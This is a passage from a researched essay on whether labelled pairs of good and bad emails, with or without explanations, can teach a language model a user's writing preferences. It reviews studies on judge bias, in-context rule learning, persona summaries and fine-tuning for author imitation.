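Without labels, a model probably prefers the stock email. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that models recognise and favour their own writing. Later work linked this to a preference for familiar text in general, and the stock email is very familiar to the model.

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a model scored stories on eleven aspects of creativity without being told whether a person or a model had written them. People scored the two kinds of story differently on only two aspects, authenticity and elaboration, and slightly favoured the model-written ones. The model scored them differently on all eleven aspects and strongly favoured the model-written ones.

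Examples may not remove this bias. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of its base version 82.0% of the time without examples and 78.0% with them. In five other comparisons, examples changed the rate by at most 2 percentage points. Some of this preference may be justified, because a chat model's answers are often better than a base model's. The paper's examples were also meant to guide models in giving verdicts, whereas Sam's would directly contradict the model's preferences.

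A claim about who wrote a text can change the verdict even more. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and paired each with GPT-4's attempt at the same style. They asked 556 people and 13 models which passage matched the style better.

| Authorship shown | People who chose GPT-4's passage | Models that chose GPT-4's passage |
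|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the authors' names on the same passages moved the models' choices by 34.3 points and people's by 13.7. The plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect on the models. With no names shown, the models did not favour GPT-4's passages, so the bias toward machine-written text doesn't appear in every test.

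This is a reason for Sam not to label the two emails "mine" and "the AI's". The model would probably accept that Sam's email is better, but perhaps because a person wrote it, which wouldn't help the model decide what to tell Tom first. The labels "top-rated" and "low-rated" avoid this problem.

Some of what Sam dislikes may come from an email's setting rather than its text. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) examined 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors flagged text as AI-generated, and surveyed students in Vermont about what makes writing seem AI-generated. Students pointed to neutrality and a lack of emotion, while editors pointed to enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people often react to a mismatch between a text and its setting. Their study concerns text that seems artificial, which isn't always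 unwanted, but the conclusion applies to Sam too. "I hope this email finds you well" might suit a first message to a client but is odd in one to a colleague down the hall. If Sam's prompt included the two emails without the request, the model would have little basis for learning that distinction.

### When a pair fits more than one rule

Even if the model accepts that something in the text makes Sam's email better, a single pair of examples can't show whether it's the length, the tone, the missing greeting or the order of the points.

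In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied which rule a model adopts when its examples fit two rules equally well. They used two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 16 labelled texts. In one illustration, the texts labelled 1 were favourable film reviews and those labelled 0 were unfavourable restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for either opinion or topic. The two rules gave different labels for the test texts, such as favourable restaurant reviews, so the model's answers showed which rule it had adopted.

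GPT-3 classified by opinion 92.4% of the time. The figure fell to 1.1% when the prompt included the instruction "Classify based on the topic", and to 0.5% when the labels were "movie" and "food" instead of 1 and 0.

Other rules were harder to convey. In one task, the standard question was whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second. Si and colleagues tried to get text-davinci-002 to label the pairs instead by genre (government documents or fiction) or by whether the second sentence was longer than the first. The table shows how often the model followed the intended rule, and the average for all the alternative rules in four kinds of task.

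| Change to the prompt | Genre | Length | Average, all alternative rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 27.3% | 30.5% |
| Labels that name the rule's categories | 95.5% | 22.8% | 54.9% |
| An instruction stating the rule | 70.7% | 34.1% | 54.7% |
| An explanation after each example | 76.4% | 53.8% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples fit only the intended rule | 66.0% | 40.1% | 51.6% |

The last row is the most relevant to a prompt that has pairs but no explanations. Eight of the sixteen examples contradicted the model's preferred rule, and none contradicted the intended one. On the Bayesian account, those eight examples should have led the model to follow the intended rule, but it did so only about half the time. The earlier calculation, in which one well-chosen bad email was enough to reverse the odds, would have greatly overestimated the effect of such an example on this model. However,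 text-davinci-002 dates from 2022, and the label-flipping experiments suggest that more capable models give more weight to examples that contradict their priors.

In these tests, text-davinci-002, the fine-tuned model, rarely used length when it could use the standard question instead, whereas the base model used length 52.3% of the time. The fine-tuned model favoured whichever rule resembled a familiar task. By the same logic, a current chat model would most likely read Sam's pair as a request for a concise or informal email, because people often ask for those and rarely ask for an email that opens with the least the reader has to do. This is an inference from classification tasks, but if it is right, brevity is a risk because people often request it, not because length is easy to measure.

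A correct verdict on a new pair wouldn't prove that the model had found Sam's rule. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, point out that a judge choosing between two texts can easily be right for a bad reason, and that training which rewards only the verdict then reinforces the bad reason. Their remedy uses a second model, trained on critiques by people. It lists the points that a sound comparison of two texts should cover, and checks the judge's comparison against the list. If the judge gets m points right, leaves out u and gets e wrong, it scores

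2m / (2m + u + 2e)

For Sam's pair, the list might have three points: what comes first, the missing greeting and the dry remark. A judge that mentions only the greeting scores 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. If it also wrongly claims that the stock email opens with the total, it scores 2/(2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4, because it has made one wrong claim and still misses two points. The judge earns this credit only if its verdict is right. Li and colleagues had critiques for 12,000 pairs and verdicts without critiques for another 48,000. Their method improved two small judges on all seven benchmarks they used, including LitBench.

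### Judging well and writing badly

A model may have the right rule and still not apply it when writing. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) studies this in assistants that store a user's preferences and have to decide which ones suit a request. For instance, a preference for jokes might suit a note to a friend but not a letter to the tax office.

In a test called BenchPreS, Gemma 4 31B correctly ruled out 99% of the unsuitable preferences when the prompt asked it only to decide which preferences were suitable. But when the prompt asked for the text, the model used the unsuitable preferences. GPT-5.4 rated how strongly they showed in the text on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average rating was 9.44.

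Jang and colleagues then had models decide which preferences to rule out and write the text in a single response. The text mostly followed the stated decisions, but the decisions were worse. Ministral 3 8B ruled out 84% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to decide, but only 19% when it also had to write. The errors therefore usually arose because the models decided differently when the prompt also asked for text, not because they failed to follow a good decision while writing.

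To see what had changed, Jang and colleagues calculated a score for each decision:

score = log p(apply the preference) − log p(suppress it)

A positive score means that the model applies the preference. For Ministral 3 8B on BenchPreS, an instruction to write an answer raised scores by about 3 on average, before the model had written any of it. A suitable preference that scored +2 and an unsuitable one that scored −2 would then score +5 and +1. The model would still distinguish them, because the gap is the same, but it would apply both. An instruction to add only the words "Task completed." raised the scores by 0.1.

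The model did better when one call made the decisions and a second call received them in its prompt and wrote the text. Gemma's rating for unsuitable preferences fell from 9.44 to 1.06 on BenchPreS, but only from 8.30 to 5.23 on a second test. Reasoning did not work as well, since Gemma scored 9.57 on BenchPreS with reasoning on, and still scored 5.08 when instructed to make the decisions within its reasoning.

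These models applied preferences too readily, whereas Sam complains that the model ignores them. If anything, the results suggest that the model will overuse Sam's manner, perhaps by putting a dry remark in a message of condolence, rather than write Tom a stock email. The study is still relevant to Sam because a model may not use the same judgement when it writes an email as when it picks the one Sam would send. Sam could copy the study's remedy by using one call to ask what Tom most needs to know and another to ask for the email. Jang and colleagues did not test this with contrastive pairs.

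Other researchers have reported the opposite gap, with models writing better than they judge. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that a model's ability to generate need not depend on a matching ability to understand, although in people it seems to. Its experiments with text and images supported this, with some variation between tasks.

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models are better at judging their own answers than at generating them. A model answered each question several times and then chose its best answer. If it judged better than it generated, the chosen answers would score higher than answers picked at random. In 54 of 56 tests, the chosen answers did not score significantly higher. On arithmetic problems, the chat version of Llama 2 70B fell from 42.5% to 36.6% when it chose, while GPT-4 Turbo rose from 93.6% to 94.3%. The stronger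 models generally gained a little from choosing.

This is weaker evidence against models' judgement than it appears. Choosing between answers can only help if they differ in quality. GPT-4 Turbo could gain at most 6.4 points on the arithmetic problems by choosing, and less if it made the same mistake every time it tried a problem. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that models are equally good at generating answers and choosing between them. When the researchers replaced wrong answers with more obviously wrong ones, the models chose much better.

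The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they gave their models different things to tell apart. Jang and colleagues' models sorted suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, while those in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* had to choose among their own answers, which were often similar. Sam could need a model to do either. Telling Sam's email from the stock one should be fairly easy, but choosing among ten stock emails to Tom would be difficult and hardly worth the effort.

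Choosing among drafts is more useful when the drafts vary. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then ranked the stories with one of the judge models they had trained. People tended to prefer the story the judge ranked first to the one it ranked last. Selection by a good judge can therefore improve what a user receives without changing how the model writes, though the best and worst of 64 stories are easy to tell apart.

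### A sorting test for Sam's emails

Sam could find out which premise fails by having the model choose between emails before it writes any. The test needs new requests, each with two emails and a record of which one Sam would send. Some pairs would contain Sam's own email and the stock one. Others would distinguish between the possible rules, for example a long email that opens with the right fact and a short one that doesn't. The prompt should hide who wrote each email, and the model should receive each pair in both orders.

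The model would sort the same pairs three times, once with no examples, once with a few labelled pairs in the prompt, and once with those pairs plus explanations. In a fourth run, the prompt would also ask for a new email after the verdict, to check for the shift that Jang and colleagues found. With 60 pairs, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 6 points, so the test would reveal only large effects.

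The predictions below are reasoning and not findings.

| Result | Likely cause | Prediction for Sam's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| High score without examples | The model recognises what Sam wants but doesn't write that way | More pairs will add little; choosing among varied drafts may help |
| Well below 50% without examples, high with pairs | The model detected the difference but preferred the stock email | Labelled pairs should improve the emails |
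| High score only with explanations | The pairs fit several rules | Pairs alone will teach the wrong rule |
| High score except when the shorter email is the wrong one | The model has learned brevity | Short emails that still put the wrong fact first |
| About 50% in every run | The model can't detect the difference, or Sam's choices are inconsistent | No prompt of this kind will do much |
| High score that drops when the model must also write | The request for text changes the judgement | Deciding and writing in separate calls should help |

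The closest published experiment is in *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well a model can predict one person's choices. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, with the option of calling a pair neutral. They then watched replays of their sessions and explained their choices aloud. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, predicted each annotator's verdicts on 60 unseen pairs, with up to eight of that person's earlier verdicts in the prompt. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

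| In the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| The person's labelled examples | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Labelled examples and the person's reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

The gains are small, but some of them came from information about the individual. He et al. found that prompts containing the target person's examples gave higher accuracy than prompts containing other people's (47.7% against 45.0% for harmlessness, and 51.5% against 47.1% for helpfulness). The best overall combination was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons, which raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% for harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% for helpfulness. Adding examples beyond the fourth made little difference on average.

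Two further results suggest that the models learned little about each annotator. Their predictions were not significantly better than always guessing that annotator's most common verdict. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the models predicted the verdict correctly in 36–37% of cases. He and colleagues count this as a success because predicting the majority's verdict would always be wrong in those cases. However, a random guess would be right 33% of the time. Sam's preference for emails that most people would call less polite is this kind of disagreement.

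Sam's task may be easier in one respect, because Sam has one fairly definite standard, while the annotators judged answers that could differ in many ways. Nobody measured how consistent the annotators' choices were, so the best achievable score is unknown. He and colleagues also only had models predict verdicts, not write answers, so the link between sorting well and writing well remains untested for contrastive pairs.

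### Labels that need no judge

Fine-tuning can avoid some of these problems, depending on where its labels come from. DITTO labels each text by who wrote it, so even a strong bias towards stock emails in the model can't reverse the labels. The training works the same way whether or not the model could have told the good email from the bad one.

Other methods have the model judge the answers. In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model scores its own answers and learns from pairs of high- and low-scoring ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues accept that judging answers this way is easier than finding the single best one, but they suspect that weak judgement is why the gains shrink after a few rounds. Prompting methods can have the same weakness. TICL, for example, relies on the model to judge which of its own answers are bad.

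A rough calculation shows how much a weak judge costs. Suppose that the better answer in each pair exceeds the other by d on Sam's own scale, and that the judge labels a fraction a of the pairs correctly. The average advantage of the answers labelled good is then

a · d − (1 − a) · d = (2a − 1) · d

With perfect labels, this advantage is d. At 62% accuracy, the average for English functional documents on WritingPreferenceBench, it is 0.24d. In the formula of Jin and colleagues, the gain from the first step of DPO is proportional to this advantage, so a judge with 62% accuracy would produce about a quarter of the gain from perfect labels. The result could be worse if the judge's mistakes mostly favour familiar text, because training would strengthen the stock style in the cases where Sam most wants to change it.

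Knowing who wrote each email is enough to identify the better one, but not to explain why it is better. So even when every label is correct, a pair can fit several rules, whether it is used for training or in a prompt.

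## Whether explanations add to the examples

When a pair of examples fits several rules, the obvious remedy is to state the right one. Sam does this in a sentence after the two emails in the prompt, explaining that the top-rated email starts with the least that Dana has to do. People who favour explanations think one such sentence can replace several additional pairs, because it identifies the difference that matters.

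Others think the explanation may do more harm than good. Sam's email is also short, slightly dry and free of pleasantries, and the explanation covers none of this. A model that relied on the stated reason might write to Tom, "I hope you're well! You only need to join for the budget," which puts the right fact near the start but keeps the model's default style. On this view, the model learns more if it has to work out the differences.

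### Eight mistakes, with and without reasons

In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) compared examples with and without explanations on mathematics problems. They tested seven models: Llama 3 70B Instruct, WizardLM, Amazon's Titan Text G1 Express, and two versions each of Cohere's Command R and Command R+. Every prompt contained eight worked problems. One version gave only the right answers, another gave a wrong answer and then the right one, and the third added an explanation of the error between them. Weaker models produced the wrong answers, and GPT-4 wrote the explanations. In one example, the wrong answer divides the calories in a bag of cookies by the number of bags in a box, and the explanation is that the two should be multiplied.

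The four datasets ranged from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (PRM800K). On each one, the models solved new problems, corrected wrong answers and judged whether answers were right. On PRM800K they also judged individual steps. Pairs without explanations beat right answers alone in 85% of the 91 combinations of model, dataset and task, and beat pairs with explanations in 88%.

On average, models given pairs alone solved 1.6 percentage points more of the new problems than models given only right answers, and 1.9 more than models given pairs with explanations. The gains were larger for correcting answers (4.4 and 2.2 points) and for judging them (5.6 and 6.2, on a different measure of accuracy). These are the shares of GSM8K problems that each model solved:

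| Model | Right answers only | Pairs | Pairs with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.8% | 93.3% | 92.8% |
| WizardLM | 91.3% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Command R+, newer version | 75.6% | 86.3% | 82.0% |
| Command R+ | 69.7% | 79.9% | 76.0% |
| Command R, newer version | 78.9% | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Command R | 63.1% | 60.5% | 56.7% |
| Titan Text G1 Express | 29.7% | 34.7% | 33.2% |

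The original Command R is the exception, solving the most problems with right answers alone, both here and on two of the other three datasets. The gain over right answers alone also varies by dataset. More than half of the average gain comes from GSM8K, while on ASDiv, another set of fairly easy problems, the gain is about zero. Adding wrong answers sometimes clearly lowered scores. Llama 3's score for judging answers to algebra problems fell from 66.6 with right answers only to 56.6 with pairs of right and wrong answers, and to 55.7 when the pairs also had explanations.

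Pairs are longer than right answers alone, so Alazraki and colleagues also tried fourteen right answers, which are about as long as eight pairs. The pairs still did better in over 80% of cases. The researchers did not control for the length of the explanations, so some of the harm may come from the extra text. The format may also have led models to write an explanation when the task called for an answer, although they left room for long outputs in case this happened.

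Alazraki and colleagues then checked whether the models had worked out the reasons for themselves. The models judged answers to GSM8K problems and explained their verdicts. Four annotators rated 300 of these explanations as poor (0), fair (1) or good (2), without knowing which prompt had produced them. The average was 0.68 with prompts containing only right answers, 0.98 with pairs, and 1.01 with pairs and explanations. The researchers call the explanations inferred from pairs high-quality, although their average rating was only about "fair". But including GPT-4's explanations in the prompt barely improved the models' own, which suggests that GPT-4's contained little the models couldn't infer.

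### Lessons without the mistakes

Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*, arguing that a model needs an explicit lesson to learn from a mistake. Their method, LEAP, starts with a few solved problems, usually three. The model attempts each problem 15 times. For each wrong attempt, it receives the right answer, explains what went wrong and writes a general principle for avoiding the error. In one version, it then condenses these principles into about five points. The final prompt contains the solved problems and the principles, but not the wrong attempts.

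GPT-4 gained the most. Its accuracy on DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning about a passage, rose from 72.1% to 79.6%, but on GSM8K only from 93.6% to 94.2%. Claude 2 did slightly worse on GSM8K with principles than without. Gemini Pro gained 3 points on DROP but lost at least 2.7 on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several sources. Zhang and colleagues thought Gemini Pro's principles for HotpotQA were correct but too closely tied to the examples they came from.

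Principles made Llama-2-70B worse at GSM8K. It solved 52.5% of the problems without them, at most 50.6% with principles it wrote itself, and at most 51.0% with principles written by GPT-4. GPT-4's principles were better, but Llama-2-70B failed to apply them.

Zhang and colleagues argue that bad examples need a stated lesson. As evidence, they cite their attempt to reproduce the gains that Chia and colleagues reported from faulty reasoning. Improving the code that extracts the final answer changed GSM8K scores by more than 10 points, and the faulty reasoning then gave no advantage over ordinary examples. This adds to the doubts about Chia and colleagues' result. But the faulty reasoning was shuffled nonsense, so its failure is weak evidence about examples of real mistakes.

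LEAP and the experiment by Alazraki and colleagues may not conflict, because LEAP adds principles to right answers, while Alazraki's prompts add explanations to pairs that already include the mistakes. If a mistake and the lesson drawn from it carry much the same information, either one could help, and adding the other would make little difference. This fits GPT-4's results in Gao and Das's tests, where it scored about the same with a pair, an instruction derived from the pair, or both. ChatGPT, however, did better with both.

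### Who knows the reason

In the Bayesian account, an explanation is one more piece of evidence about which rule Sam is following:

evidence from an explanation = log [ p(explanation | rule A, pair) / p(explanation | rule B, pair) ]

Rule A is that an email should open with the least the reader has to do, and rule B is that it should be short. If Sam writes the explanation, what it says depends on which rule Sam holds. If Sam's sentence about Dana is 20 times as likely under rule A as under rule B, it adds log 20, or 3.0, to the log odds of rule A. But a model that has only the two emails would write the same explanation whichever rule Sam held, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the explanation adds nothing to the log odds.

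An explanation written by the model contains no information about Sam that wasn't already in the pair. But writing out the difference between the two examples may still help the model apply it, much as writing out the steps helps with a long sum.

In mathematics, the model isn't missing any such information. Anyone who knows arithmetic can find the mistake in a wrong answer, so the pair already determines the explanation. Alazraki and colleagues' results are therefore a reason to doubt explanations that a model derives from Sam's emails, but they provide little evidence about an explanation that Sam writes. Si and colleagues' experiment is closer to that case because its examples fit two rules equally well. Explaining the intended rule roughly doubled how often the model followed it.

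A stronger model has no access to Sam's reason either, but it may be better at predicting which reasons are likely. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet. In *Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes* (2024), a stronger "teacher" model supplies this kind of judgement by grouping a weaker model's mistakes by cause and writing principles for each group. When the model being corrected writes the explanation, as in LEAP and TICL, it relies on the same judgement about what matters that produced the stock email.

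### Summaries that models write

Some systems summarise a user's choices in a general description instead of explaining each pair. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on people who had compared chatbot answers, either on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two unnamed models, or in PRISM, an international study of preferences.

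In their method, a model guesses which answer a user chose and gives a reason. The method discards the reasons behind wrong guesses, and the model turns the rest into a short description of the user, called a persona. The method also selects past choices that help predict the user's other choices. The table shows how often two Llama models then predicted new choices correctly.

| In the prompt | 8B, Chatbot Arena | 70B, Chatbot Arena | 8B, PRISM | 70B, PRISM |
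|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

The margin of error is about 4 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.2 for PRISM. For the larger model, the examples account for all of the gain. The smaller model reached 61.6% on Chatbot Arena with both examples and a persona, but only when it wrote its personas from instructions that the researchers had refined using the larger model. Ryan and colleagues conclude that examples are crucial because they convey details that personas miss. However, many of their examples included the model's reasoning about the choice in each pair, so the table compares a general summary with specific explanations and doesn't show how the pairs would have done without any explanation.

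The personas were also rather generic. PRISM's participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched that statement. Personas written by the 70B model matched their own user's statement 56.1% of the time and a random user's about 46% of the time.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, found the same fault in summaries of labelled pairs. In ELIX, one of their datasets, each user wants explanations at one of five levels, from a child's to an expert's. Llama 3.2 3B summarised each user's preferences from four labelled pairs. Its summaries were mostly 400–700 tokens long and had much the same structure for every kind of user. The summary for a child reported a preference for "formal and structured language", roughly the opposite of what the child wanted.

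The same model then wrote new explanations for each user, with either the pairs or a summary in the prompt. GPT-4o, which had a description of the user, compared these with explanations written without any information about the user. A win rate of 50% therefore means no benefit.

| In the prompt | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four labelled pairs | 3,175 tokens | 49.3% |
| Summary | 536 tokens | 47.4% |
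| Summary, with an instruction to keep it short | 79 tokens | 47.5% |
| Summary by a trained model | 53 tokens | 63.8% |

Making the summaries shorter did not help, but training the model that wrote them did. The training rewarded a summary, z, for making the user's preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one when another copy of the model, with fixed weights, received z in its prompt:

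margin(z) = β · log [ p(y⁺ | x, z) / p(y⁺ | x) ] − β · log [ p(y⁻ | x, z) / p(y⁻ | x) ]

This is the margin from DPO, except that the change in probability comes from the summary instead of new weights. Suppose a summary of Sam's taste is "Sam likes clear, professional emails." It might raise the log probabilities of Sam's email and the stock email by 10 each, which gives a margin of 0 even though the summary is accurate. "Open with the least the reader has to do" might raise the log probability of Sam's email by 20 and that of the stock email by 2, which gives a margin of 1.8 with β at 0.1.

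The training used 20,000 samples, each from a different user, so Sam couldn't repeat it alone, though one trained summariser can serve many people. The summariser may also have succeeded partly by learning a short list of likely preferences, since ELIX has only five kinds of user. On Roleplay, a dataset of detailed and varied characters, its summaries won only 55.4% of comparisons. Sam's rule about what comes first may not be among the preferences such a summariser learns.

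Chen and colleagues also gave the pairs and the 3B model's summaries to stronger models. In the table, Review is a dataset of users who want either positive or negative reviews, and either short or long ones. The margins of error are 5 to 8 points.

| Dataset and model | Labelled pairs | Untrained summary | Trained summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIX, Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.4% | 60.0% | 70.2% |
| ELIX, DeepSeek-R1 | 79.4% | 74.5% | 70.9% |
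| Review, Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.8% | 54.7% | 74.1% |
| Review, DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 61.9% | 84.9% |
| Roleplay, Claude 4 Sonnet | 14.0% | 40.7% | 37.6% |
| Roleplay, DeepSeek-R1 | 47.7% | 58.2% | 62.9% |

On ELIX and Review, both models did better with the pairs than with the untrained summaries, and on ELIX the pairs did at least as well as the trained summaries. The untrained summaries did worse partly because a weak model was describing the user to a strong one. When Llama 3.2 90B wrote them instead, Claude's win rate on ELIX rose from 60.0% to 69.4%.

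A summary can be safer than pairs when the pairs cover topics unrelated to the new request. In Roleplay, the pairs covered many such topics, and including them cut Claude's win rate to 14%. A summary leaves out most of the pairs' text, so the model has less irrelevant material to copy. If Sam's only examples were emails about sales figures and the next request was for a eulogy, a short description of Sam's style might do less harm than the emails. Chen and colleagues did not test pairs and summaries together.

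### Whether people can explain what they want

Sam's explanation can contain information that no model has, but only if Sam can put it into words. The DITTO participants' written prompts did slightly worse than their examples, which suggests that putting such information into words is hard.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, compared two sets of guidance for responding to children's mistakes in mathematics. How to respond is a matter of judgement, even though the subject has right answers. The first set was a three-step method that other researchers had set out after interviewing four expert tutors. For the second, Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. GPT-4o then replied to new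 mistakes using one set or the other, and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human.

The experts' three steps raised the average score by 0.47 over no guidance, and GPT-4o's guidance raised it by 0.72. Without the conversations, GPT-4o's guidance raised the score by only 0.43, so the paired replies contributed to the gain. Forcing the guidance into three steps lowered the score by 0.09, which is weak evidence that a narrow explanation can lose part of what the examples show. In a second experiment, people who had never tutored mathematics also wrote higher-scoring replies with GPT-4o's guidance than with the experts' steps.

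But the scores may not reflect what the experts wanted. GPT-4o's guidance scored highest on caring because it included separate steps for praising the pupil's effort and ending with encouragement, which resembles a chat model's usual manner. Its replies scored 0.68 higher than the experts' own. Cho and colleagues report similar findings with other models as judges, but those models may favour the same style. A judge that rated emails to Dana this way might well score the stock email above Sam's.

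People may also be able to explain more than the three steps show. The steps describe a general method, and two of them offer ten options, whereas Sam's sentence explains one particular pair. Explanations of individual pairs helped a little in *PERSONAJUDGE*.

Sam could also correct reasons that a model suggests. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this with 899 people, who each made 20 choices, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. A statistical model, not a prompted language model, estimated each person's preferences. After every choice, some participants saw three inferred reasons, such as a liking for emotional depth, and could confirm or remove each one. Others could change how strongly each reason applied.

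Confirming or removing reasons improved predictions of other choices by 4.5 points for the dilemmas but did not improve them for films. Adjusting the strength of the reasons improved predictions by 2.3 points for the dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The corrections helped most when the system had few choices to learn from, which is Sam's situation.

Participants preferred the descriptions of their taste that used their corrections, even in the film test where the corrections had not improved predictions. Sam might likewise approve of an explanation that does not improve the emails. Running the sorting test with and without the explanation would be a better check than Sam's approval.

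## How far a prompt can outweigh a trained-in style

Even with good examples and an accurate explanation in the prompt, the style the model learned in training may outweigh Sam's preferences. Advocates of fine-tuning think it usually does. Part of their evidence is DITTO's comparison with few-shot prompting, but that comparison gave each method only seven texts per author. A later experiment with literary prose gave both methods far more material.

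### Fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had people and models imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood, Haruki Murakami and Han Kang. The 28 human writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, received the same prompt as the writers. It contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style by doctoral students of literature, and a summary of another real passage by the author. The writers and models each had to write that passage afresh in up to 450 words.

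The researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise every excerpt. In each training record, the prompt was a request for a text with that content in the author's style, and the answer was the author's own excerpt. This is supervised fine-tuning on good examples alone. The researchers excluded the passage that the model would later have to imitate from the training data.

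Readers then compared a model's excerpt with a human writer's, without knowing which was which. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people. Readers chose which excerpt was better written and, separately, which was closer in style to the author's original passage, which they could see.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 75% chance has odds of 3. Here, the odds ratio is the odds that a reader picks the model's excerpt divided by the odds that the reader picks the person's. If readers pick the model's excerpt with probability p, then

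odds ratio = [ p / (1 − p) ] / [ (1 − p) / p ] = [ p / (1 − p) ]²

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a lower one favours the human writers. Each ratio is the square of the odds of experts choosing the model's excerpt, which makes their preference look stronger than it was. For style, experts chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt 74% of the time, nearly three times as often as the writer's. Those odds are about 2.86, and squaring them gives the reported ratio of 8.16, apart from rounding.

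The table gives each odds ratio, followed in brackets by the share of choices that went to the model. The prompting figures are averages across the three models.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

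Experts clearly preferred the human writers to the prompted models, but fine-tuning reversed that preference. General readers saw little difference in style between the prompted models and the human writers, and they already thought the models wrote better. They agreed with one another little more than would be expected by chance, while the experts agreed moderately well.

Whether a prompt can outweigh the trained-in style therefore depends partly on the reader. Sam, an expert on Sam's own emails, notices that style at once, but Dana may be more like the general readers and find nothing wrong with it.

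### One prompt, three models

The averages hide large differences between the prompted models. These are the shares of experts' choices that went to each model:

| Model | Style | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 17% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 32% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 74% | 58% |

Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's share for quality by 39 points, but prompted Claude was already 24 points ahead of prompted GPT-4o. The margin of error put Claude's share between 33% and 54%, so the experts may have thought it wrote about as well as the people did. For style, Claude was only 6 points ahead of GPT-4o, though 21 ahead of Gemini, and no prompted model came close to the fine-tuned GPT-4o.

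Given the same 20 excerpts and the same description, one model wrote prose that experts usually rejected, while another wrote prose that they accepted almost half the time. This counts against any general claim that a prompt can't overcome a trained-in style. Someone who dislikes one model's emails might get better results by trying the same prompt on another model than by adding to the prompt.

The human writers' results are better evidence for fine-tuning. The writers worked from the same prompt as the models, and experts preferred their imitations, so the prompt contained enough for a skilled person to do the task well. The writers could choose authors they knew, but the models had probably been trained on those authors' books too, since developers use very large collections of books. A lack of information about the authors therefore seems unlikely to be the only reason the prompted models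 failed.

### What changed besides the weights

Fine-tuning also gave GPT-4o much more of each author's writing than the prompt did. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) calculated that fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as the prompt, on average. That count probably includes repeated passes over the same text. Training went over most authors' work three times, and Tony Tulathimutte's total was 0.89 million tokens, though he had published only two books, which would ordinarily contain far fewer. If so, fine-tuning used closer to 200 times as much distinct text as the prompt.

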